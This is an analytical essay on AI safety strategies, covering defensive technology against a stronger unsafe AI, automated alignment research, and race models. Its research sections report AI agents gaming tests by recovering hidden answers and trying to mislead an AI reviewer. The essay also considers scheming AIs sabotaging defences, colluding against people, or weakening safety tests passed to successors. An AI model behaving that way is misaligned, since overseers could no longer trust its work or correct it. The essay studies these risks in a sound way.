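A reviewer of Christiano's dispute with Yudkowsky suggested replacing the term "pivotal act" with "AI defence system". The new term does not specify the form of defence, but still implies that developers need an aligned AI strong enough to run it. The reviewer also doubted that people could build such a system by dividing the work into small steps and checking each one, as Christiano hopes to do.

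Christiano's own argument is less obviously about defence. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he suggests that aligned AI can consume the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. Here, free energy means easy gains that nobody has taken yet, such as poorly secured computers, mispriced assets and inventions just within reach. If aligned AIs have already secured the computers, corrected the prices and made the inventions, a new unsafe AI has less to grow from. The aligned AIs don't have to find it or fight it, and their owners would do much of this work anyway for profit.

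However, a weak AI can take only the gains it can find, and a much stronger one would find others. The free-energy argument therefore supports relying on a weaker safe AI only if it arrives early and the next AI is not too far ahead of it. These conditions fit the gradual progress Christiano expects better than the sudden leap Yudkowsky fears.

### How the balance shifts as both sides spend more

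The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Analysts often express it as a ratio. If a state has to spend $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the ratio may change when both sides spend more. This matters for AI because it lets attackers and defenders do much more of the same work, such as searching software for bugs.

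Their cyber model starts with a program that contains N undiscovered bugs. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the attacker can use only the bugs that the defender has missed. The chance that the defender has missed any particular bug is (N − D)/N, so the attacker can expect to have

A × (N − D)/N

usable bugs. Neither side can find more than N, however hard it looks.

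The table applies the formula to a program with ten bugs. The first column measures the attacker's effort by the number of bugs the attacker would find if the program had enough of them.

| Attacker's effort | Usable bugs if the defender makes the same effort | Usable bugs if the defender makes half the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 15 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

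When an attacker and a defender both search only a little for software bugs, they rarely find the same ones, so more searching by both gives the attacker more bugs to exploit. As both search harder still, the defender finds nearly all the bugs and the attacker has almost none left. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also find it in ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps in its line that a larger one would fill.

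The last column is the most relevant to a weaker safe AI. A defender that puts in half the attacker's effort still ends up secure, but after a longer and more dangerous period. The attacker has up to five usable bugs instead of two and a half, and the danger ends only when the attacker's effort is twice as high. In this model, the defender can survive any gap in effort as long as it eventually finds all the bugs.

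The model assumes that nobody adds new bugs, but real defenders have to find bugs faster than programmers write them. It also accounts for effort but not insight. If the defender's weaker AI could never recognise two of the ten bugs, a stronger attacker could always use those two, and one might be enough. But similar tools on both sides would help the defender, because the two sides would be more likely to find the same bugs.

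In some kinds of conflict, defence never gains the advantage as both sides spend more. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting. On average, one missile gets through if ten come, and a hundred get through if a thousand come. More spending on both sides keeps helping the attacker unless the defender can fill the air with interceptors, but those would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest attacks with pathogens as a subject for future work.

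### Cyber defence in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave organisations that maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could look for flaws in their code before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, reports that about 50 partners had used the model to find more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Finding flaws used to be the slow part of the work, but checking them, reporting them to the people responsible and fixing them now takes longer.

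According to an unreviewed note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Anthropic had by the same date reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, who had confirmed fixes for only 97, about 6%. That count excludes fixes that the partners made to their own products, and many maintainers had probably had only a few weeks to respond. Even so, the low rate shows why D in the formula should be the number of bugs that defenders fix. If they found all ten bugs but fixed only 6%, an attacker who also found all ten could use 9.4.

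Defenders also have limited time. Open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind in cyber skills, so an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive in the second half of 2026, or later if it proves unusually hard to match. If maintainers kept fixing about 100 flaws every six weeks, they would have fixed about 500 after seven months, less than a third of the number Anthropic had reported by May.

Anthropic has since given about 150 more organisations access. In announcing the expansion, it said it was shifting its support from finding flaws towards reporting them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed. OpenAI also restricted GPT-6 Astra. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities.

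These schemes give the defenders the strongest model available, so they don't show that a weaker safe system can hold off a stronger unsafe one. They help a developer that is already ahead and willing to share its lead.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin argues that cyber defence will become much easier in the long run, because developers will run excellent bug-finding AI on every program before releasing it, leaving attackers little to find. He concedes that an attacker who had such an AI first could do a lot of damage. He also expects some flaws to remain, because it is hard to say precisely what a program should do and companies won't bother to perfect code that doesn't affect security. But he thinks the systems that keep people alive can become extremely secure. His evidence includes a falling trend in bug rates from a survey compiled by an AI tool, which is weak support for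 such a strong claim.

Fixes also help only those who install them, so a hospital that keeps running old software stays vulnerable. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which examines organisations with lagging security, points out that greater investment can favour defenders only if companies actually invest. Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment legally liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. That would give every owner a reason to secure their machines, but such laws would take years to pass and enforce.

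*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that the tools that find flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Anthropic accepts this but hopes that AI will give defenders a lasting advantage, partly by writing new software with fewer bugs. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking which side the balance favours probably isn't very useful, because the goal is to push it towards defence either way. This is sensible advice for a government choosing what to fund, but a developer deciding how much capability it can give up for safety needs to know where the balance lies.

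The answer depends on the software. If people can prove that a small, critical program has no flaws of a certain kind, even a far stronger AI won't find one. Defenders could then protect that program against AI years ahead of their own, as long as the proof also covers the hardware and the people who operate it. For most of the world's software, defenders currently need a model as good as the attackers' and a head start of several months.

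### Biological defence

Buterin's essay responds to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its worst ending, a misaligned AI releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through the population. Once nearly everyone is infected, the AI triggers the weapons with a chemical spray. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains extraordinary powers in the scenario while everyone else's defences stay almost the same. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to put filters, lamps and sensors in buildings.

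He estimates the effect of combining several measures against airborne disease:

- Cleaner air, through filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light, could cut transmission by a factor of 4.
- If people learned at once that they were infected and stayed at home, transmission could fall by a factor of 3.
- Strengthening the immune system in the lungs and airways could cut it by a factor of 1.5.

Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, by Buterin's rough guesses. The measures have not been trialed together to produce that figure. An outbreak shrinks when each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Early Covid-19 cases infected about 3 others on average, which would fall to about 0.17. Estimates for measles range from 12 to 18, so an 18-fold cut would bring even the highest down to 1. But Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20 for the combined effect, and a tenfold cut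 would not stop measles.

The benefit also depends on how widely people adopt the measures. If the measures cut transmission 18-fold where they are installed and have no effect elsewhere, stopping a disease like early Covid-19 would require installing them in the places where about 71% of transmission happens. For a disease where each case infects 15 others, the figure would be 99%. An attacker who can make a more contagious disease can therefore defeat a programme with high but incomplete coverage.

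Air filters are useful to a weaker defender because they trap particles regardless of how clever the virus's designer was. Detection is nearly as useful. A standard PCR test finds only genetic sequences that its makers already know, but equipment that reads all the genetic material in a sample can reveal a new virus. If enough places used this equipment, it would be hard for a biological weapon to spread around the world undetected.

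Vaccines and drugs are harder because they have to suit the particular pathogen, which the attacker chooses. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein-predicting model might not easily find cures for toxic agents designed by a somewhat weaker model. In that case, the defender could lose despite having the better AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage.

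Buterin proposes slowing the disease while people make a vaccine. In an imagined outbreak in 2042, people update their pocket air testers to detect a virus that scientists sequenced the day before. About 60% wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they are infected. Combined with filtered air, this is enough to shrink the outbreak, while instructions for making a vaccine take weeks to arrive. The plan works only if people have bought the filters and testers before the attack.

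Defensive technology also offers little protection against some threats. Buterin admits that his biological argument doesn't cover mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise) or mosquito-sized killer drones. He thinks neither could produce the sudden, complete victory described in *AI 2027*, and that people could find ways to defend against them.

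He also doesn't claim that people would survive a biological war unharmed. He hopes that a high chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already has a powerful position to lose. That risk would do less to deter an AI that expected its developers to shut it down anyway.

A defender whose AI was years behind might still succeed against an ordinary airborne disease if defensive equipment was already in place almost everywhere, but even a defender with a better AI might fail against a pathogen that needs a specific cure.

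### Persuasion

AI has already passed skilled people at persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from AISI and the University of Oxford, AI out-persuaded debating champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are the stronger evidence, because people who say they have changed their minds may not act differently afterwards.

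As a defence, Buterin proposes an AI adviser that runs on a person's own device, is loyal only to them, and warns them about scams, false claims and manipulative techniques. A superintelligent persuader would then face a person helped by a slightly less intelligent adviser. He cites Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that checks messages on the user's phone, as an early example. Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI and human persuaders doesn't measure how much such an adviser would help.

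A weaker adviser might be useful, since finding a flaw in an argument is often easier than inventing a convincing one. But this defense can be attacked in ways that a mathematical proof or an air filter can't. An argument can mislead without containing anything false, for instance by leaving out the strongest point on the other side. A persuader could also undermine the user's trust in the adviser, or convince people that they don't need one.

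Buterin accepts that getting everyone to use such tools quickly would be very difficult. He thinks it might be enough to protect the people who make important decisions, such as politicians, civil servants and some company staff, many of whom already consult several AIs. Protecting only them would be a smaller job, but an attacker would then know which few people to target.

Yudkowsky doubts that anyone will build defences of this kind in time. In a comment written before he read Buterin's essay, he asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, the delusions some people develop in long conversations with chatbots. He argued that if defensive AI naturally stayed ahead of harmful AI, someone would have built it before the problem appeared. This one missing product is a fair example of how little people prepare, though it doesn't prove that the defence is impossible.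 Nobody yet has a good estimate of how large a capability gap an adviser could make up for in persuasion, so a developer shouldn't count on it making up for a large one.

### Who would build the defences?

Buterin's argument depends on the second-strongest AI being on people's side, which Kokotajlo doubts. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) accepts that careful preparation could defeat any particular attack, but thinks the defenders would probably lose if their aligned AI was six months behind, because the stronger AI might sabotage their defenses or think of an attack they had missed. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expects the alignment tax to set a careful company back by more than that.

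Tom Davidson, another researcher, thought a six-month delay was acceptable because installing defences across the world and an AI takeover would each take years. The two sides disagree about how much the leading AI has to build before it can win. Six months could be decisive if it needs only software and persuasion, but if it needs factories and drones, the defenders can see it building them and use the time to prepare.

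The defenders might not have an independent AI. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that in *AI 2027* the best AIs all belong to one coalition, so people would be asking their enemy to design their protection, and it could deliberately do this badly. Davidson suggested that a company's staff could ask human experts to list the most promising defences, and become suspicious if the AI had missed a good one. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could put money and effort into many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it. People would disagree about whether the omissions meant anything, just as they disagree about whether AI companies' promises of good governance are sincere.

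Having several rival AIs helps only if at least one is aligned. Lukas Finnveden, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, expects that several misaligned superintelligences with no aligned rival would cooperate against people and divide the gains. Another commenter thought one of them might get a larger share by siding with humanity. A third objected that people couldn't enforce such a deal or check that the AI meant to keep it, so the AI would betray them once it no longer needed them.

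Buterin says the objection he found most compelling is that AGI may arrive before people can build the defensive technology. If AGI were only a few years away and liability laws weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that let them run only if three international bodies all signed a permit every week. The signatures would apply to every chip at once, so the bodies couldn't shut down only one country's chips. Consumer devices would be exempt.

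This pause would give time to install defences, and careful developers could also use it to catch up. But the bodies would need the same kind of international agreement as a moratorium, and governments would have to get the component into chips before the emergency. Buterin also worries that armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster, would demand an exemption.

### Gaining power without attacking anyone

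Defensive technology is least useful against an AI that doesn't attack. An unsafe AI could sell better products than its competitors, invest the profits, and pay for political campaigns that suit its interests. All of this can be legal, and its customers would be better off in the short run. Firewalls and vaccines protect what people already have, but they don't stop an AI from gaining a growing share of future economic output.

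Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is about this wider competition. The free-energy argument helps a little, since aligned AIs that take the easy profits early leave fewer for AIs that arrive later. But they would have to stay competitive to keep taking profits as the opportunities get harder, and defence was supposed to make that unnecessary.

An AI that wins customers can also weaken defences, since buying the company that makes air filters would be easier than finding a virus that gets through them. Kokotajlo suggests that the first misaligned AIs might drive rival companies out of business with superior products, or use political influence to bring about a merger. No independent developer would then be left to create new protective devices.

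Governments could try to limit this with competition law, taxes, or rules about what an AI may own and how it may spend money on politics. But any country that adopted strict rules would lose some of the AI's products and investment to countries that didn't, so governments would face much the same competitive pressure as the developers.

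## Can an early, costly aligned AI make alignment cheaper for its successors?

Defensive technology doesn't reduce the alignment tax, so careful developers would still lose ground to careless ones in ordinary commerce. They could try to reduce the tax by accepting a high one once, for an AI good enough to do alignment research, and then using its results to align later systems with a lower tax. Researchers often call this bootstrapping.

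### From research assistants to Superalignment

In Wei Dai's "research assistant" story, a project with a small lead builds limited AIs to help with its safety or capabilities research. These could be oracles, imitations of human researchers, or narrow AIs that earn money for more chips and staff. Dai expects the assistants to help bring about one of his other success stories, not to end the danger by themselves.

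Jan Leike made the plan more definite in a 2022 post, *A minimal viable product for alignment*. A minimal viable product is the simplest version worth releasing. Leike's equivalent is an AI just capable and aligned enough to speed up alignment research and so help people align stronger systems. It wouldn't have to be a complete solution to alignment.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever, to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after forming it. Leike wrote on leaving that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power. A company that bootstraps has to fund safety research for years before it sees any savings.

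In *AI for AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith uses the title phrase for the wider strategy of deliberately steering frontier AI labour towards improving safety. In an April 2025 talk at Anthropic (*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*), he said that whether people can safely automate alignment research is "basically the key question for solving alignment". He thinks people have a real chance of doing so but could fail in many ways (*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, 2025). His intermediate goal is an "alignment MVP", an AI that matches the best human experts at alignment research.

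### What one heavy payment buys

Suppose each new generation of AI takes six months to build without safety work, and safety work adds 50%, or three months. A careful developer spends an extra six months, once, on an automated alignment researcher. Its results cut the added time for every later generation to 10%, or about 18 days. The table uses these invented figures to show how far the developer falls behind a rival that does no safety work.

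| Generations built | Delay at 50% every time | Delay with the automated researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 6.6 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 7.2 months |
| 3 | 9 months | 7.8 months |
| 10 | 30 months | 12 months |

The investment saves time overall by the third generation, but only compared with bearing the full alignment tax in every generation. The developer never recovers the first six months unless the tax becomes negative or its rival starts to bear it too. The developer also needs most of its lead at the start, and six months is near the upper end of the leads researchers have measured.

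A developer could shorten the initial delay by building the automated researcher alongside its main model. The researcher doesn't have to be the strongest AI available, and it can be slow and expensive to run if its research is good enough.

### Experiments that a computer can grade

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a problem that resembles supervising an AI smarter than its supervisors. A small model labels training examples, often wrongly, and the agents have to train a larger model on those labels. A method's score is the share it closes of the gap between the small model's performance and what the larger model would reach with correct labels. If the small model is 60% accurate and the larger one would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the larger model to 75% scores 0.75.

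Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23 on a dataset of people's preferences between chat answers. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, though another promising one failed on code. The team then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, and the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they didn't adapt the method well enough.

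The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct. In coding, they ran the programs to see which worked, which defeated the purpose of learning from the small model. They recovered hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues conclude that designing good tests is becoming the difficult part of such research.

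A later experiment dealt with alignment more directly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, power seeking, inventing facts and flattering users by agreeing with them. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each attempt went as follows:

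1. An agent read earlier research, chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
2. AI monitors checked that the code matched the description and didn't use test questions or copy a stronger model.
3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. A separate program scored the model on three to five tests of the fault. It disqualified the method if the model had become significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

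The last step matters for the alignment tax because it excludes fixes that make a model much less useful, at least on those three kinds of task. For all ten faults, the top method improved the model's score on a further test the agents had never seen. Improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. These researchers proposed a total of 30 methods for seven of the ten faults. For each of the seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human proposal, taking 6.4 hours on average. But each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't test and improve it, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per fault, and the best of 150 noisy scores is partly luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and they acknowledge that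 researchers at leading AI companies might have done better.

In a separate test, 30 runs that started from the human ideas did about as well as 30 where the agents chose their own direction, so human guidance may add little on problems this well defined.

The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the GPUs, while Anthropic pays its human researchers $150 an hour. A safe version that cost ten times as much would run at $40 an hour, still far less than a human researcher. If it were also ten times slower, it would overtake the best human ideas in less than three days. An automated researcher could therefore be worth using for this kind of work even with an alignment tax far above the 10% that Leike thought might be prohibitive in the commercial market.

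The most relevant test of bootstrapping used one model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's index. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, against 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5's winning solution used only about 2,400 training examples, while Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons to train its Llama 2 chat models.

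If results like this held more widely, they would greatly reduce the cost of alignment. But the early Opus 4.8 had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was trying to improve its score on the same kind of audit that produced the 65%. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training for other skills. The blog version of the study has the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but "well-characterized" is an important qualification because the agents need a test for a fault before they can reduce it. The most dangerous faults of future systems may be ones nobody has thought to test for.

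The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most often they resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight attempts they tried to mislead the AI reviewer. None of the study's reported methods came from cheating. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about an AI that is.

### Research without a score

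Much of alignment research has no score to improve, so researchers have to decide which question to ask, what evidence would answer it and when to abandon an approach. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested these abilities in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One, from AISI, was about the personas that language models adopt, which bears on alignment. The other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper, plus GPUs for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

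The researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering successfully, including searching the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their research judgement was much weaker. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, poorly designed tests and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

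The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which found many of the same weaknesses as the human experts. One agent's reviewer never recommended acceptance in up to fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may currently be better at judging research than producing it, which would allow developers to use AI reviews to train AI to do better research. They can't confirm this, because both papers were bad and the reviewers might have rejected good ones too.

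Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. But the problems were similar when the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software.

That September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, though this figure doesn't measure how much useful research they produced. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People also still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

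OpenAI's claim is based on its own measurements, but it is consistent with the experiments. An automated intern can test many fixes for a known fault, while Leike's plan eventually needs an AI that can also discover which faults matter. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says it doesn't yet know how to safely reach AI that fully improves itself and stays aligned.

### Convincing research that is wrong

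Better research skills wouldn't settle whether people can trust the results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) argues that automated research could convince developers that a dangerous AI is safe even if no AI is deliberately sabotaging the work. The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps people align and assess the next. Before people deploy a new generation, they need a reliable estimate of the chance that it is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden goal.

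Making that estimate involves judgements that people tend to get wrong. Nobody can safely test the real situation, so developers have to decide how much they can infer about it from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models.

They also have to combine many pieces of evidence that may share a flaw. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing a scheming AI. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten share a false assumption that makes them miss it, the overall chance is slightly above 5%. Someone who treated the studies as independent would underestimate this chance by a factor of more than 8,000, even if each study's stated error rate was correct.

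Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find, partly because training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Copies of one model are also likely to share the same blind spots. The copies can produce more research than people have time to read, and eventually arguments that nobody can follow. Some errors may look strange to people. An agent might name a file "scheming_test" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

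In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and gave up the idea when experiments and a better theory contradicted it. But an alignment researcher might discover a mistake only after the AI is in use, when it could be too late to correct.

There are two main proposals for training AIs to do such research well. The first is to train them on similar tasks with clear answers, such as predicting the results of honesty experiments, and hope the skill carries over. But this teaches an AI about honesty only if the experiments measure it. The second is scalable oversight, which splits a difficult judgement into smaller ones or has AIs debate each other so that people can judge the result. Bowkis and colleagues think existing versions don't properly handle pieces of evidence that rest on the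 same hidden assumptions.

Carlsmith would start with empirical alignment research, where experiments give clearer feedback, and use the gains to make progress on the harder conceptual questions. Christiano is more optimistic about checking in general. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he says AIs will be able to suggest ideas, spot problems in them and propose changes well before they can double the pace of AI research. Kirgis and colleagues' experiment with AI reviewers gives some support to his claim about spotting problems.

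People can also measure how well checking works before relying on it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts judge work with help from AI, then comparing their verdicts with experts'. This would show which methods of oversight help people judge work they could not have assessed alone. The results would be weaker evidence about research that no human expert can assess.

### Passing alignment on

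If each generation of AI helps align the next, an undetected failure may spread to every later one. A subtly misaligned AI might weaken a safety test, leave a flaw in the training data, or recommend a method that gives its successor the wrong goals. It might do this deliberately or through bad judgement.

Suppose each generation has a 95% chance of passing its alignment on intact to the next, and a failure is permanent. The chance that ten handovers all succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The table shows how quickly small risks add up over successive handovers.

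| Chance each handover succeeds | 5 handovers | 10 handovers | 20 handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

For a 95% chance of getting through ten handovers, a developer would need each one to succeed about 99.5% of the time. Larger steps would mean fewer handovers, but each would probably be riskier, because the researcher would be assessing a successor much stronger than itself.

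The 60% figure is too pessimistic for cases where people can notice a failure and try again. If they catch half of the bad handovers, and each new attempt has an independent 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten handovers succeed rises to about 77%. If they catch 90% of them, it rises to about 95%. Better checks can help as much as a better alignment method, though each retry takes time.

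The calculation also assumes that each handover succeeds or fails independently of the others. If the uncertainty is instead about whether the method works at all, and a sound method works every time, all ten handovers succeed with 95% probability. But the chance of success could also fall from one generation to the next, as systems become harder to understand and better at hiding their aims.

This was a central disagreement when people revisited Yudkowsky's list in 2026. One critic shared Christiano's view that developers only have to handle small steps, since the methods used on GPT-3 never had to work on GPT-5.4. A defender of the list replied that a small increase in ability can suddenly give an AI a way around its safeguards, just as a wall stops a thief only until he learns to climb it. Another participant argued that Anthropic's evidence about its models was already getting weaker,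 because it depends partly on the models being unable to hide misalignment.

Both sides accept that methods need updating as models improve, but they disagree about whether developers will get a warning before a step that goes badly wrong. The answer determines how much alignment research people can get from AI before it becomes too dangerous to use.

### Speeding up both sides

The skills that let an AI study alignment also let it build stronger AI, and OpenAI describes both as work for the same automated researcher. *Automated AI R&D and AI alignment* points out that much alignment work consists of debugging code, running computers and preparing data. Progress in ordinary AI engineering will therefore help alignment too. The difficulty is making alignment research speed up at least as much as other AI research.

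Suppose building a system takes 12 months of capabilities work and six months of safety work, a tax of 50%. AI then makes the capabilities work four times faster and the safety work twice as fast. Each now takes three months, so the tax has risen to 100%. A developer planning a pivotal act might still welcome the change, because safety now uses up three months of its lead instead of six. A developer that has to compete indefinitely is worse off, because it used to advance at two thirds the speed of a rival that skips safety work and now advances at half.

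A commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* thinks capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research. Developers can ultimately judge capabilities research by revenue or by how many chips the economy produces, but for alignment research they must rely on fallible human judgement. A failed attempt to make AI more capable also wastes only time and money, so developers can try again. If the commenter is right, hard work on automating alignment research may not close the gap between the two.

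Christiano replies to a slightly different worry, that AI will improve itself to a lethal level before it can help with alignment. He expects AIs that can double the pace of AI research to greatly speed up alignment research too, so both timetables shorten. He concedes that this doesn't solve the problem. If both speed up equally, the alignment tax stays the same as a percentage, and it falls only if people give alignment more than its usual share of the AIs' time.

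Companies have strong reasons to use that time for other things. In August, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run its Astra models, and the computing power those models used in one type of training fell by 59.2% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. OpenAI concluded that discussions about the pace of AI should consider where computing power goes when its use is restricted. A company that promised a fixed share of its automated researchers to safety would need to report that share regularly so that outsiders could tell whether it had kept the promise.

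### Different demands from a pivotal act

Bootstrapping asks less of the first aligned AI than a pivotal act does, but more of everyone who comes after it.

| | Bootstrapping | Pivotal act that stops all rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Ability the aligned AI needs | About that of a leading alignment researcher | Enough to stop every rival and survive the response |
| How often alignment has to work | In every generation | In one very powerful system |
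| What people must be able to judge | Whether the research is sound | Whether the AI will carry out the act safely and stop |
| Lead needed | Enough for the first system, plus any tax that remains | Enough for the safety work and the act |
| What rivals have to do | Use the results, or be too far behind to matter | Nothing |

A developer that bootstraps doesn't need an AI that can defeat armies, so its plan should alarm governments less, although they might fear automated researchers as much as emulated ones. But a pivotal act doesn't need a long series of successful handovers, and it works even on rivals who have no interest in safety. Yudkowsky's plan to emulate fifty fast researchers falls between the two, since it uses one powerful system to do a great deal of research.

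A developer could also start with bootstrapping and use the results to align a system strong enough for a pivotal act. This would require several safe handovers as well as a large lead, but the developer would not have to align the most dangerous system with today's methods.

A developer that doesn't plan to stop its rivals needs them to adopt its cheaper alignment methods. Any company would want a cheap fix for faults that customers complain about, such as inventing facts or obeying instructions hidden in a web page. Customers are much less likely to notice that a model has stopped seeking power, so a careless company would have little commercial reason to use a method that prevents only this, even at an alignment tax of 5%.

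## Do races become safer when there are fewer competitors?

A company that skips a safety method to stay ahead might use the method if it had fewer rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this idea into a small mathematical model, and economists studying AI races still cite it in 2026.

### The basic model

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI under these rules:

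1. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and m, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill, m, measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When m is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible skill to the highest.

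In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in AI research, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. They looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve by changing only its own. Every team then picks the same s and has a 1/n chance of winning. To find s, consider a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount d:

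- Its chance of winning rises by d/m. The team overtakes a rival only if it would otherwise have come a close second. With more rivals it comes second less often, but the top two are closer together, and these effects cancel out.
- Winning is worth s × e more to the team than letting a rival win, because its own win is worth s on average and a rival's is worth s × (1 − e). The gain is therefore d × s × e / m.
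- The team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by d. The cost is d/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

s = m / (n × e),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

When m and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams each choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. The derivation assumes at least one rival, but a lone team would choose 1 because, with nobody to beat, it has no reason to accept any risk.

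The number of teams matters only because a team with many rivals will probably lose, so the extra risk it takes seldom takes effect. With enmity at e = 0.5, two teams choose full safety, while five choose a safety level of 0.4. Halving enmity has the same effect on the formula as halving the number of teams, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between groups as well as encouraging them to merge.

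### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. The table shows the chance of disaster when enmity is 1, calculated from their formulas.

| Teams | m | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
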